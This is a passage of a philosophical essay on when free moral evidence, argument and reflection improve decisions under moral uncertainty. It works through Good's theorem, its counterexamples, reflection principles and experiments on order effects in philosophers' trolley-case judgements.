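In *Instrumental Rationality, Epistemic Rationality, and Evidence-Gathering*, Buchak (2010) attributes such cases to the risk that evidence will mislead. Under expected utility theory, the chance of being guided towards a better choice always compensates for that risk, but for a more cautious person it may not. Campbell-Moore and Salow point out that if morality requires people to maximise risk-weighted moral value, avoiding evidence is sometimes morally permissible. MEC weights credences in the ordinary way, but Russell's oracle case shows that people who use it can still face the problem.

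Some philosophers treat the refusal of free evidence as a serious objection to theories like Buchak's. Ahmed and Salow reply that learning a little is itself a gamble, so we shouldn't expect a theory designed for cautious people to recommend it every time. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* offers a way to keep both such theories and the value of free evidence. More evidence makes more plans available, including the plan of ignoring it, so it can't hurt someone who is sure to follow whichever plan looked best beforehand. The foundation head could accept the survey and resolve to buy nets whatever the result. But if the survey left her thinking it as likely as not that hens matter, she would have to buy nets even though her own rule scored the campaigns more than nine times as high. It's hard to see why a conscientious person should stick to her plan in that case.

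### Vague credences

MacAskill and colleagues represent credences as exact numbers for convenience. They believe everything in their book could also be said with imprecise credences, but this is doubtful for the value of information.

Suppose a grant for hens is worth 10 if hens matter and 0 if they don't, while a grant for people is worth 4 either way. The head of a foundation has credence 0.5 that hens matter, so the hen grant has an expected value of 5. An ethicist then offers her his opinion for free. She thinks his chance of being right could be anything from 10% to 90%. Whether he tells her that hens matter or that they don't, her credence spreads from 0.5 to the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9.

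Suppose she follows a cautious rule that ranks each option by its lowest expected value across the credences she allows. The hen grant now scores 1, so she chooses the grant for people. Whatever the ethicist says, she will switch from a grant worth 5 to one worth 4 if she listens to him, and she can foresee this. Statisticians call this spreading of credences dilation.

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld showed in 2008 that Good's theorem can fail when credences are imprecise, as London and Mohseni (2025) note in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, agree that the theorem can fail, but they try to limit the consequences by favouring decision rules that merely permit people to avoid free evidence over rules that require them to avoid it.

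The problem is real for ethics because nobody can say precisely how reliable moral argument is. But it depends on combining vague credences with a cautious rule. If she averaged her doubts about the ethicist into a single 50% chance that he is right, she would learn nothing from him and keep the grant worth 5.

### Misjudged evidence

The theorem measures the value of evidence by the chooser's own credences, which may be badly wrong. Suppose the foundation head believes that a free survey is 90% reliable when it is really 70% reliable. She calculates that it is worth 23,400 QALYs. But because she will fund the hens whenever the survey favours them, reading it loses her 3,800 QALYs on average. If the survey is no better than a coin toss, the average loss is 31,000 QALYs. In either case she would do better not to read it, but she can't discover this from her own calculation, because it assumes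 the survey is 90% reliable.

Ahmed and Salow credit John Geanakoplos with showing how the theorem can fail when people process evidence badly. His list includes wishful thinking, forgetfulness, stubbornness, failures of imagination and taking a signal at face value. For example, a colleague who cares about animals might pass on every good argument for helping hens but none against it. A careful reader would allow for this and treat a month without new arguments as weak evidence against helping hens. A reader who takes each argument at face value will only grow more convinced that hens should be helped, whether or not that is true.

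Someone who suspects she makes errors like these is in a different position, because she can anticipate the danger. Ye cites an argument by Sven Neth that the theorem can fail for people who aren't certain they will update rationally, which describes almost everyone who thinks about ethics. Someone who suspects such errors can keep reading but discount the verdict heavily, or ask a person with different biases to check it, although checking takes effort.

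Free information can make even a flawless reasoner's decision worse if she can't tell exactly what her evidence is. Ye describes a clock with no markings, whose single hand points in one of four directions, numbered 1 to 4. From a distance, a person can tell the hand's position only to within one place. She can bet that it is at an odd number or that it is at an even number, and either bet wins 40 cents or loses 60. Without looking, she thinks odd and even equally likely and declines both bets. Suppose she looks, and the hand is at 1. Her evidence leaves 4, 1 and 2 open, two of which are even, so she bets on even and loses. She makes the losing bet wherever the hand is, so looking is certain to cost her 60 cents.

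She can't correct for this, because if she knew that her evidence left open exactly 4, 1 and 2, she could work out that the hand was at 1, and her eyesight isn't good enough to tell her that. Good's proof assumes that the possible findings exclude one another, but in this case they overlap. Ahmed and Salow, who use a clock with sixty positions, concede that the problem disappears if a glance makes her more than 50% confident of the true position. They add that nobody thought the value of looking depended on that. Nilanjan Das concludes from such cases that free evidence isn't always valuable.

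Moral evidence may well be hard to identify. For example, someone who dismisses a good argument has moral information without realising it. But the clock is misleading only because every position on it is next to positions of the opposite kind, and there is no obvious reason why moral evidence would point away from the truth so systematically. Ordinary bias is a much more likely source of harm.

Ahmed and Salow propose a weaker principle that their examples do not refute: people should make their actions depend on the true answer to a question whenever they can do so for free. Learning the answer is one way to do this, but a gambler could also program a computer to place her bet according to a fact she never learns. No such device exists for ethics, so a funder can make a grant depend on whether hens matter only by relying on somebody's fallible judgement.

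### Other people's responses

Acquiring information can also do harm because of how other people respond to it, which London and Mohseni credit Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971. The standard example is insurance, since people can insure each other against a loss only while nobody knows who will suffer it. Something similar could happen on a foundation's board. Suppose one member cares most about animals and another about people, and the chair will give the whole budget to whichever cause a forthcoming report favours. Both members would rather have half the budget for certain than an even chance of all or nothing. They could agree to split it before the report comes out, but afterwards the member whose cause it favours would have no reason to share.

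Sometimes the decision to inquire itself provides evidence. In an example from Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reliable predictor has put $1 in a black box if she expected a certain person to check whether it was raining, and $2 in a white box if she expected him not to. He initially thinks the two predictions are equally likely. If he doesn't check, he will take the white box, which by those odds is worth $1 on average. If he does check, he will conclude, whatever the weather, that she expected him to, and he will take the black box, which by the same odds is worth 50 cents on average.

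Skyrms argued that such failures arise only under evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what it is a sign of. In his view, the theorem holds under causal decision theory, which counts only what an act would bring about. Schwarz's example uses causal decision theory, so if it works, Skyrms's defence of the theorem is incomplete.

Moral inquiry can similarly reveal something about the inquirer. A business partner may trust someone because she never questions whether her promises still bind her, and he may leave if he hears that she has started to. This matters for governments and large foundations, whose deliberations attract attention, but hardly matters for someone reading ethics at home.

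### Following a favoured theory

So far the chooser has averaged over moral theories in some way. Someone who instead follows only the theory she finds most credible may have little reason to investigate ethics.

Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in theory T1 and 0.4 in theory T2. Option A is worth 10 according to T1 and 0 according to T2, and option B is worth 0 according to T1 and 10 according to T2. If she maximizes expected choiceworthiness (MEC), she picks A, which has an expected choiceworthiness of 6. If she first makes a free inquiry that identifies the correct theory 90% of the time, she will follow its result even if it favors T2, because that result would raise her credence in T2 to about 0.86. She then has a 90% chance of choosing the right option, so her expected choiceworthiness rises to 9.

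If she follows her favoured theory, she makes the same choices, both before and after the inquiry, but values the inquiry differently. Judged by T1, and assuming T1 is true, acting now is worth 10. The inquiry is worth only 9, because it has a 10% chance of leading her to reject the right option.

| How she values the inquiry | Choose now | After a 90% reliable inquiry | After a perfect inquiry |
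|---|---|---|---|
| MEC | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| By T1, supposing that T1 is true | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| By T1, without supposing that it is true | 10 | 5.8 | 6 |

The last row uses T1's values but her own credences about what the inquiry will find. She thinks there is a 40% chance that a perfect inquiry will favour T2, in which case she will do something T1 considers worthless. A follower of T1 who reasons this way should avoid even an infallible answer.

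She might reply that she wants to act on whichever theory is correct, and that the inquiry raises her chance of doing so from 60% to 90%. This is a sensible aim, but it requires her to give T2 some weight when deciding whether to investigate. She then needs a reason for giving it no weight when deciding what to do.

Even then, the inquiry could make her choices worse, because her rule leaves out how much is at stake. Makins describes a lottery winner who could give her money to a malaria charity or to her relatives. On an impartial view, the charity is worth 1,000 and the relatives 10. On a view that favours family, the charity is worth 40 and the relatives 60. Suppose she has credence 0.55 in the impartial view (Makins uses 0.4). Under both MEC and the favoured-theory rule, she would choose the charity, which has an expected choiceworthiness of 568. Suppose she then makes a free inquiry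 that is right only 60% of the time. It has a 49% chance of supporting the family view, which would raise her credence in that view to 0.55. If she follows her favoured theory, she will then give the money to her relatives. Averaged over both possible verdicts, the expected choiceworthiness of her gift falls to about 356. Under MEC, she would choose the charity whatever the inquiry found, and would lose nothing.

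On Harman and Weatherson's view, what matters is which theory is true. If T1 is true, the person with credence 0.6 was already going to act rightly, and an imperfect inquiry can only put that at risk. If T2 is true, she was going to act wrongly, and the inquiry will probably lead her to act rightly instead. She can't tell which theory is true, so the view gives her no guidance on whether to inquire.

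### When knowing changes what one owes

Schwarz also imagines someone who would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography, and who can find out who the villain is before choosing between them. Once she knows, she will prefer the biography, so she is right not to find out. This violates the condition that utilities stay fixed, because she would enjoy the novel less if she knew the villain. A commenter on Schwarz's post replies that reading a mystery is a different act when you already know the villain. On that description, the theorem still holds but doesn't apply to this case, because finding out removes her best option.

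Moral knowledge may have a similar effect. Harry, who was choosing between chicken and a vegetarian meal, may be less to blame for eating chicken if he honestly believes it is harmless. Suppose eating it is wrong, and a lifetime of doing so counts as 10 units of wrongdoing if he doesn't know it is wrong and 15 if he does. If he learns the truth and then gives up chicken with probability p, his expected wrongdoing is 15 × (1 − p). Learning reduces it only if p is more than 1/3, so a weak-willed person could have a moral reason to stay ignorant.

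This result depends on counting blame toward how good or bad an option is. What Harry knew when he ordered lunch makes no difference to the hen. If only outcomes matter, as in the original grant example, moral knowledge affects the value of a choice only by changing what people do. The condition is more likely to fail on views where character or conscience matters, or where knowledge creates new duties. For example, a civil servant who realizes that a policy is unjust may acquire a duty to speak up that her less reflective colleagues don't have, and she may fail to fulfill it.

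Without some penalty of this kind, learning something and then not acting on it does neither good nor harm. If the foundation head had only a 50% chance of acting on a verdict for hens, the 90% reliable survey would be worth half as much to her, or 11,700 QALYs. Even if she acted only on the findings she liked, she could expect to do no worse than if she had never looked, provided she weighed each finding correctly. Each change she made would be an improvement on average, and otherwise she would do what she had already planned.

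Philosophers also dispute whether moral ignorance excuses anyone. MacAskill and colleagues discuss the question only briefly and refer readers to Harman, who has argued that people who do wrong because of false moral beliefs are often still blameworthy. Ignorance seems an even weaker excuse for someone who could have learned the truth for free but refused because he was afraid of what he would find. If Harry's refusal makes him as blameworthy as if he had known, then he also loses 15 units by staying ignorant, and learning is worthwhile if there is any chance that he will act on what he learns.

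## Learning from arguments and from ideas not thought of before

The foundation head learned something new from her surveys, which was which side of a debate had the stronger case. A philosophical argument may give her no new facts, but draw a conclusion she had missed from premises she already accepts. Philosophers also think of theories and distinctions that nobody had considered. The formula for V fits neither kind of learning well, because it requires a credence for every theory and finding in advance and assumes that she already knows what her beliefs imply.

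### Arguments that add no new facts

In the standard Bayesian model, a rational agent is certain of every logical truth. The usual reason given is that anyone less than certain of a logical truth would accept some bet against it that is sure to lose. Such an agent can't learn from a valid argument, because she already knows that its premises imply its conclusion. Hearing the argument changes none of her credences, so V is zero.

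Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, finds this demand absurd. He argues that not knowing the smallest prime above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. The demand also makes ordinary science hard to explain. Einstein supported his theory of gravity with an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Because he already knew about the oddity, it couldn't raise his confidence by itself. On Garber's account, his confidence rose because he discovered that the theory explained the oddity. People test moral theories similarly, by working out whether a theory implies that things they already know to be wrong are wrong.

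In 1967, Ian Hacking proposed a repair that requires a person's credences to be coherent only across the possibilities that her own knowledge leaves open. She can then be unsure whether an argument is valid, so checking it can be valuable. Garber objects that tying coherence to what a person knows gives up much of the mathematical structure that makes the Bayesian model useful, and that philosophers dispute what knowledge is.

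I. J. Good's theorem about free information assumes a fixed set of credences to update, but he later suggested that probabilities can also change through thinking alone. He called these probabilities "evolving" and later "dynamic", and connected them with computer chess, where a program has complete information about the board and can still improve its estimates by calculating. In Garber's reconstruction, someone who discovers that one claim implies another must adjust her credences to fit the implication and then restore coherence as best she can.

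That leaves her a lot of freedom. Suppose the foundation head is 90% sure of a general principle about pain and has her usual 1% credence that hens matter. She then learns that the principle, together with facts she already accepts, implies that hens matter. She can no longer be more confident in the principle than in its consequence, but she could raise her credence that hens matter to 90%, lower her credence in the principle to 1%, or settle anywhere in between. The first response would move her grant to the hens, and the second would leave it with nets. If she can't say in advance how she ought to respond to an argument, she can't calculate what hearing it would be worth.

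Garber's own repair, published in 1983, treats "the principle implies that hens matter" as a single claim with no internal structure, so a person can give it a credence as she would any other claim. She gives credences only to the few claims relevant to her problem. Garber adds the condition that anyone who is sure of a claim, and sure that it implies another, must be sure of the other too. He proves that a person can meet this condition, obey the laws of probability and still be uncertain about almost any implication. When she learns that an implication holds, she updates on it as she would on any fact. In his example, a hypothesis and the claim that it implies something already known each have a probability of 0.4. Learning that the implication holds raises the hypothesis's probability to 0.75.

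The foundation head can now estimate the value of checking the argument about pain. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that the implication holds. This consists of a 0.8% chance that it holds and both the principle and the claim about hens are true, and a 4.2% chance that it holds and both are false. If she learns that it holds, her credence in each should become 0.8/5, or 16%. The hen campaigns would then have an expected value of 608,000 QALYs, which is 508,000 more than the nets. If the implication fails, she buys nets as before. Checking the argument is therefore worth 5% of 508,000, or 25,400 QALYs, although it adds no fact about hens.

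She couldn't have given the implication much more than 5%. She started out at least 89% sure that the principle was true and hens didn't matter. If the implication holds, those can't both be true, so she could give it at most 11%.

Garber's theorems establish which credences she may have, but not which of these she should have. Learning that a theory implies something she already believes supports the theory only if she thought the implication was more likely to hold if the theory was true than if it was false. Garber says he couldn't find an illuminating general account of when that is reasonable. She may also make mistakes in checking an argument, so reliability matters here as much as it did for her surveys. It is also odd to suppose that she had a 5% credence in the implication, since she had probably never wondered about it.

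### Ideas nobody had considered

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in her decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. In one of their examples, based on an episode in Australia in the 1920s, a conservationist considers releasing a moth to destroy the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She asks whether the moth will eat the cactus, but it doesn't occur to her that it might eat native plants instead. The real moth did eradicate the cactus, but some other pest controls that Australians introduced turned out badly. People can't predict which ideas will occur to them later, since that would mean already having them, but they can predict that some will, and they learn to recognise when this is likely.

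Steele and Stefánsson take a person's ends as given, but people can also overlook moral theories, just as the conservationist overlooked the native plants. The foundation head could add "some theory I haven't thought of" to her list and give it a credence, but she wouldn't know what it would recommend, so she would have no choiceworthiness to enter in the formula.

Someone who learns of a new moral theory has to lower her credence in the theories she already knew to make room for it. Richard Bradley models awareness growth as either dividing up possibilities a person already recognised or adding new ones, and has her keep her old credences in proportion, a rule known as reverse Bayesianism. If she had credence 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a theory of rights, and she gives the new theory 0.25, the old theories fall to 0.45 and 0.30. The rule is easy to apply but often looks wrong. Suppose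 the theory of rights appealed to her only because it condemned certain cruel acts, and the new theory condemns them too, with fewer strange consequences. The new theory should then take most of its credence from the theory of rights. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* examines whether the usual advice to leave unaffected credences alone extends to new concepts, and their book gives counterexamples to the proportional rule. Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, concludes that rationality constrains people's responses to new ideas considerably less than their responses to new evidence.

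The rules are firmer for a person who merely expects to have new ideas. Steele and Stefánsson's principle of awareness reflection extends to such ideas the requirement that her present credences match the average of those she expects to have later. Under a companion principle, she shouldn't expect her ranking of her options to change. She can still think that a year of reading might surprise her in either direction, and that possibility makes the reading worth doing.

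### Splitting an act into finer ones

London and Mohseni apply a similar principle to values and use it to prove a theorem about reflection. They imagine an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare wild orange. At first, each thinks only of dividing the fruit or fighting over it. Then the two notice that the arborist mainly wants seeds to plant and the baker mainly wants the rind for pastries. They now see that "divide the orange" covers several acts, some much better than others.

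In the model, a person takes the act A that she currently favours and splits it into two ways of doing it. She doesn't yet know what distinction she will draw, but she has credences about how the values will come out. Let u₁ and u₂ be the utilities she will give the two finer acts, and let q be the probability, once she has drawn the distinction, that doing A would mean doing the one worth u₁. London and Mohseni's refinement reflection principle requires the present utility of A to equal its expected utility after reflection:

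U(A) = E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂]

If she expected A to look better after reflection, she should already value it more highly. They also assume refinement uncertainty, meaning she sees some chance that u₁ and u₂ will differ, and they require q to lie strictly between 0 and 1.

The theorem is that, if reflection is free, her best option after reflecting has a strictly higher expected utility than her best option now. The proof uses the fact that the larger of two different numbers always exceeds an average that gives some weight to both. So the better of the two finer acts is never worse than the average in the brackets and is sometimes better. The expected value of that average is U(A), her expected utility if she acts now.

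Suppose the foundation head values a grant for hens at 10, more than any alternative. She has never asked herself whether she wants hens to live better lives or fewer hens to live bad ones. The grant could pay for campaigns against cages or for campaigns to get people to eat fewer eggs, and if she doesn't think about it, she is equally likely to fund either. On reflection, she values the campaigns against cages at 14 and the others at 6. The average is still 10, but she can now choose to fund the campaigns against cages, and she gains 4.

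Good's theorem guarantees only that free information does no harm on average, whereas this one guarantees a gain, though it may be tiny. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that the two campaigns will turn out to be worth 10.1 and 9.9, and otherwise expects no difference between them, reflection is worth 0.001, which would not justify spending any appreciable time, effort or money on it.

London and Mohseni therefore add a stopping rule. If every round of reflection uses resources of equal value, and the expected gains shrink steadily towards zero, she should continue as long as the next gain is at least as large as the value of the resources used. With gains of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, and resources worth 1.5 used per round, she should stop after two rounds, with a net gain of 3. The rule can fail if the gains don't shrink, and in philosophy one idea often makes a better one possible. If the first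 round would gain 1, the second would gain 5 and each uses resources worth 2, someone who looked only at the next gain would never start, although the two rounds together would leave her 2 better off.

### Dilemmas and bargains

Reflection can also help someone who is torn between two values and has no common scale for them. Suppose that telling a dying friend the truth scores 9 for honesty and 3 for compassion, while saying nothing scores 2 and 6. On reflection, she sees that she could tell the truth bluntly, which scores 9 and −1, or gently, which scores 9 and 7. Telling it gently beats silence on both counts, so she doesn't have to weigh honesty against compassion. London and Mohseni prove that reflection has some chance of uncovering an act like this, but they assume from the start that she gives some probability to such a discovery, and they don't show that it is likely.

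They also prove that reflection can create gains for both players in a game that had seemed zero-sum, unless the players know that it must be zero-sum, as in chess or poker.

Their result about bargaining is less secure. If the arborist wants only seeds and the baker wants only rind, each can go from half of what they want to all of it. London and Mohseni conclude that both sides gain on average whenever they might turn out to care about the parts in different proportions. They use John Nash's solution, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over not agreeing. They assume that a wider range of possible deals never hurts either side under this solution.

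That assumption is false in general. Suppose the whole orange is worth 1 to each of them, half of any part is worth half as much, and a fight would leave each at −1. An even split gives each 0.5. Now suppose that the arborist turns out to want only the seeds, while the baker gets 60% of the orange's value from the seeds and 40% from the rind. Nash's solution gives the arborist all the seeds and leaves the baker with the rind, worth 0.4, because the product of their gains is then 2 × 1.4 = 2.8, compared with 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 for the even split. If the arborist is bound to want only one part, and the baker to lean 60 to 40 towards the same one, the baker should expect to lose from the discovery. (The theorem requires value to rise slightly less than in proportion to the share, but a very slight curve barely changes these figures.)

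### What the theorem covers

The foundation head gained 4 because she could choose the better half of her grant. People who reflect often have no such choice. Suppose instead that she is unsure how much hens matter, and that the answer will make the whole grant worth either 14 or 6, with equal probability. The grant is still worth 10 to her now, but she can't pick the answer that makes it worth 14. Both ways of carrying it out will be worth the same, so refinement uncertainty fails, however much she learns.

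Her gain then depends on what the other grant is worth. If it is worth 8, she will keep the hen grant if that proves to be worth 14 and switch if it proves to be worth 6. That averages 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 8 = 11, a gain of 1. If the other grant is worth only 5, she will fund the hens either way and gain nothing.

| What reflection reveals | Gain if the alternative is worth 8 | Gain if the alternative is worth 5 |
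|---|---|---|
| Two ways of making the grant, worth 14 and 6 | 4 | 4 |
| The whole grant is worth either 14 or 6 | 1 | 0 |

Doubts about which moral theory is true usually work like the second row, since nobody can choose whether hens matter. Decision analysts already had a method for such cases. *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement* (2013) treats the expected utility that each option will have after further modelling as unknown. It compares the expected value of choosing once those utilities are known with that of choosing now, and the difference can be zero.

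Even when an act splits, the guarantee applies only to the act she currently favours. If she splits a rival worth 8 into parts worth 9 and 7, she gains nothing, because she already has an option worth 10. She must also be able to choose between the parts. She can distinguish nets that people sleep under from nets they use for fishing, but she can't buy only the first kind.

London and Mohseni describe rational choice as having two stages, "refine, then maximize", and present the first as learning about one's values. In the orange example, it isn't obvious that anybody's values became clearer. The arborist may have wanted seeds all along but not thought of dividing the fruit that way. Much of the gain the theorem describes comes from noticing better options, which a person could do without settling any moral question.

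The reflection principle narrows the theorem further, because it excludes anyone who expects reflection to give her values she would now reject.

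## Whether reflection discovers values or changes them

The foundation head now has to choose between two grants for a forest. Grant A would bring wolves back, and grant B would pay to keep them out. She loves wild places, so by her present values A is worth 10 and B is worth 0. She could first spend a year reading about how deer live and die. She thinks there is a 30% chance that she would end up caring more about the deer than about the wildness of the forest, and would then value B at 10 and A at 0.

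Suppose the year of reflection costs her nothing. If reflection reliably leads her to the truth, a 30% chance of switching means a 30% chance that A is the wrong grant. Choosing A now is then worth 7 on average, while choosing after the year is worth 10. But perhaps the year would just replace her values with different ones, as moving to a new town might. Judged by her current values, choosing A today is then worth 10, and after the year there is a 30% chance that she will make a worthless grant instead.

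| What reflection does | Choose now | Reflect, then choose | Value of reflecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovers the truth | 7 | 10 | +3 |
| Only changes her values | 10 | 7 | −3 |

There are cases in between. Let c be the probability that, if she does switch, B really is the better grant. A switch gains 10 with probability c and loses 10 otherwise, so the year is worth:

0.3 × [10c − 10(1 − c)] = 6c − 3

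She should want the year only if c is more than 0.5. If there is a 30% chance that B is the better grant, but the reading would change her mind for reasons unrelated to which grant is better, c is 0.3 and the year is worth −1.2.

The theorem that London and Mohseni proved about reflection doesn't help her here, because they set aside experiences that transform a person's preferences.

### What moral information would be about

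For a moral realist, moral information is evidence about facts that don't depend on what anybody thinks. One of those facts is which grant is better, but realism doesn't guarantee that a year of reading would reveal it rather than mislead her.

Other philosophers hold that the right values for a person are her idealised values, meaning what she would value after reflecting under specified better conditions, such as knowing all the relevant facts. On this view, moral information is information about her. She can learn from a good argument where her own thinking would lead if it went well, though another person's thinking might lead elsewhere. She can still be wrong about what to value. For example, someone might want his puppy to be happy without knowing that it is a robot that feels nothing. If he knew, he would stop caring about its happiness.

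On a third view, reflection partly creates the values it ends with. Facts about deer still help her, as do arguments about what a principle implies, because she learns from them what she would be committing herself to. But there may be no further fact about whether the wildness of a forest matters more than the pain of the animals in it. She would have to decide, and c would have no definite value until she did.

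Moral uncertainty may itself be a reason to doubt moral realism. In *Moral uncertainty and moral realism are in tension* (2022), Lukas Gloor argues that a morally uncertain person has only an unclear grasp of the supposed moral reality, so she can't be confident that it exists. A realist could answer that some moral claims are self-evident, such as that torturing innocent children is wrong. Gloor accepts this but says it provides no evidence of facts that would settle contested questions, such as whether it is good to create more happy people. He is also unpersuaded that such facts might exist but be forever out of reach, because he finds the idea of an unreachable fact of a known kind incomprehensible. That seems too strong, since how life on Earth began is clearly a question about chemistry, even though nobody knows the answer and the evidence may be gone.

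A better reply is that we can know something exists without seeing it clearly. Someone who sees a large grey animal behind some bushes can be sure that an animal is there without knowing whether it is an elephant or a rhino. Early chemists and mathematicians were perhaps in that position. Gloor answers that those fields now have agreed methods for deciding what counts as knowledge, and that ethics has none. Alchemists had no such methods either, though he thinks their ideas were too vague to refer to chemistry as we know it. In his view, confident realism could be justified only if careful reasoners would reach the same answers under ideal conditions, and he doesn't expect that they would.

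A commenter objected that the theories a person is unsure about could include the view that all moral claims are false. Gloor replied that he was arguing against confident realism, not moral uncertainty. The foundation head can therefore still use credences, but his argument implies that she should usually spread them over views about what morality is as well as over moral theories.

### Many idealised selves

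If the right values for a person are those an idealised version of her would hold, we need to specify how to idealise her. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, finds problems with each method he considers.

The most natural proposal is to give her full information, since she would then have nothing left to learn, but a being that knew everything would hardly resemble her. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, for reasons it can't explain to him, and it admits that the patterns probably aren't conscious. He would rather make a world of happy puppies, which it warns him would be a ridiculous mistake. It may have seen something precious that he can't, or its thinking may have gone badly wrong, and he has no obvious way to tell which.

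Full information may not yield a single answer either. What a person ends up valuing can depend on the order in which she reads books and meets people, even if she eventually reads every book and meets everyone. And if ordinary facts can't settle how she should weigh wildness against pain, knowing all of them won't settle it.

She could instead reflect in whatever way she now thinks best. But her views about how to reflect may conflict, just as her other values do, and they may be mistaken. Some people, for example, would choose a procedure that fixed their beliefs before they had learned much. Letting her idealised self choose the procedure is circular, like using the best voting system to decide which voting system is best. It also isn't enough for a procedure to lead to values that approve of it, because thorough enough brainwashing would do the same.

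Carlsmith thinks reflection may still be useful, because different procedures might converge or at least agree on enough. For example, none of his plausible idealised selves wants to spend its life eating as many bricks as possible, so he would be making a mistake if he did that now. If nearly all of the foundation head's plausible idealised selves preferred to keep the wolves out, it would be reasonable to count a switch to B as an improvement. If they split evenly, that judgement would be arbitrary, and he thinks she should treat them as advisers and decide for herself how far to trust each one.

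Gloor reaches a similar view in the last part of the sequence summarised in *Moral Anti-Realism* (2022). He compares doing good with being fit. A marathon runner and a sprinter are both fit, and studying fitness further won't show which one has the right kind of body. "Doing good impartially" may likewise have several defensible meanings. A person who waits to settle on one through reflection may wait forever, or end up with whichever one the procedure happened to produce, so at some point she has to form convictions.

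She might still think she should keep an open mind in case realism is true, because little is at stake if it is false. Gloor thinks this makes sense only for someone who has no firm convictions. If she already cares deeply about wild places for reasons she understands, she would lose something by giving that up (the −3 in the table), and the loss would matter to her as much as missing a moral truth would.

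The case for settling a moral question early could easily become an excuse for dogmatism, since many slaveholders were also sure of their views. It helps that Gloor's examples of good reasons for settling early include the condition that the person understands the alternatives well enough to argue for them as convincingly as their supporters do. Few people meet that condition on many questions. He also thinks people have good reason to keep reflecting if they suspect they don't yet understand their options, which describes most people who have spent little time on ethics.

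### Choosing for a changing self

Philosophers have studied the same difficulty in large personal decisions. In a 2006 paper on "big decisions", Edna Ullmann-Margalit described a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become boring, as his friends had when they became parents. He eventually had a child, became boring and was happy. The choice was wrong by his old values but right by his new ones, and she doubted that the usual standards of rational choice could determine which values should count. She noted that people often avoid facing such a decision by drifting into a new life in small steps. A funder who reads a little more about deer every month could drift from A to B in the same way, without asking whether she wanted to.

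In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul describes experiences that teach a person something she couldn't have learned in any other way and also change what she cares about. Paul argues that before having a child, a person can't know what it will be like for her, so she can't assign it a value and compare it with the alternatives. Parents can only tell her how it went for them. Paul suggests that she can instead choose based on whether she wants to find out who she would become. That may be a good reason to have an unfamiliar moral experience, but the expected value of moral information doesn't include the value of discovery for its own sake.

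Richard Pettigrew tries to keep the calculation. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes that a person should average the values of her past, present and future selves, giving each a weight. Let w be the weight the foundation head gives to the person she will be after the year, with the rest going to the person she is now. If she doesn't reflect, both will value A at 10. If she reflects and switches, B will be worth nothing to the earlier self and 10 to the later one, which averages 10w. The year is therefore worth:

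0.3 × (10w − 10) = −3(1 − w)

With equal weights, the result is −1.5. Even if only her later self counts, the year is worth nothing, because without it she would have been just as satisfied with the wolves. Respect for her future values can reduce the loss from a mere change of values, but the change is a gain only if the new values are in some sense better.

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes people who believe that their new values will be better before they can fully say why. Someone who takes a music appreciation class may not yet enjoy symphonies much. She goes because she suspects that they have value she can't yet hear, and she expects to understand her reason fully only once the class has worked. Callard calls such reasons proleptic. If the foundation head reads about deer because she already suspects that she cares too little about them, a switch to B is what she was hoping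 for, and it would be odd to count it as a loss of 10 by her present standards. Aspiring to a value differs in this way from acquiring it passively. But a recruit to a cult may also feel that its teachings contain something he can't yet grasp, so a person who welcomes a change in her values may still be wrong to welcome it.

### What moves moral judgement

Experiments can show whether people change their moral views because of things nobody would defend as reasons, though they can't show which views are true. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups the same moral cases in different orders. Order affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as the other groups'. It also affected the principles the philosophers later endorsed. Among philosophers who first considered diverting a runaway trolley with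 a switch, 62% accepted the doctrine of double effect, which treats killing someone as a means of saving others as worse than killing someone as a side effect. Among those who first considered pushing a man into the trolley's path, 46% accepted it.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two ways of killing one person to save five from a runaway boxcar. One was to flip a switch, and the other was either to push a man into the boxcar's path or to drop him there through a trapdoor. Half the participants had to wait fifteen seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

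Across both groups, 24% rated pushing and switching as morally equal if they saw the switch first, and 45% did if they saw it second. Philosophers showed effects of about the same size as the others. The instruction to reflect roughly doubled the time people took, from a median of 49 seconds to 98 on the first case, but it didn't shrink the effect. Neither did expertise on these very problems or a stable opinion about them beforehand. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the two cases equally rose from 26% to 56% when the switch came second. (The effect looks larger for them than for other philosophers, but that could be chance.)

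Wording mattered even more. The participants also chose between a safe and a risky response to a disaster. When the options described how many people would die, 79% of philosophers chose the risky one, compared with 32% when equivalent options described how many would be saved.

Some of the order effect might be legitimate, since a person who rates the switch case first may not yet be thinking about pushing anyone. But 77% of the philosophers already knew about trolley problems, and knowing about them made no detectable difference. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later work has confirmed the order effects in philosophers.

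The results count less against longer reflection, because a minute and a half with a puzzle is very different from a year of reading. The effect on principles also proved fragile. In the larger experiment, 59% of philosophers accepted double effect if they saw the switch case first and 62% if they saw it second, a difference well within chance. Still, anyone who estimates c from her own past changes of mind should expect some of them to have been of this kind.

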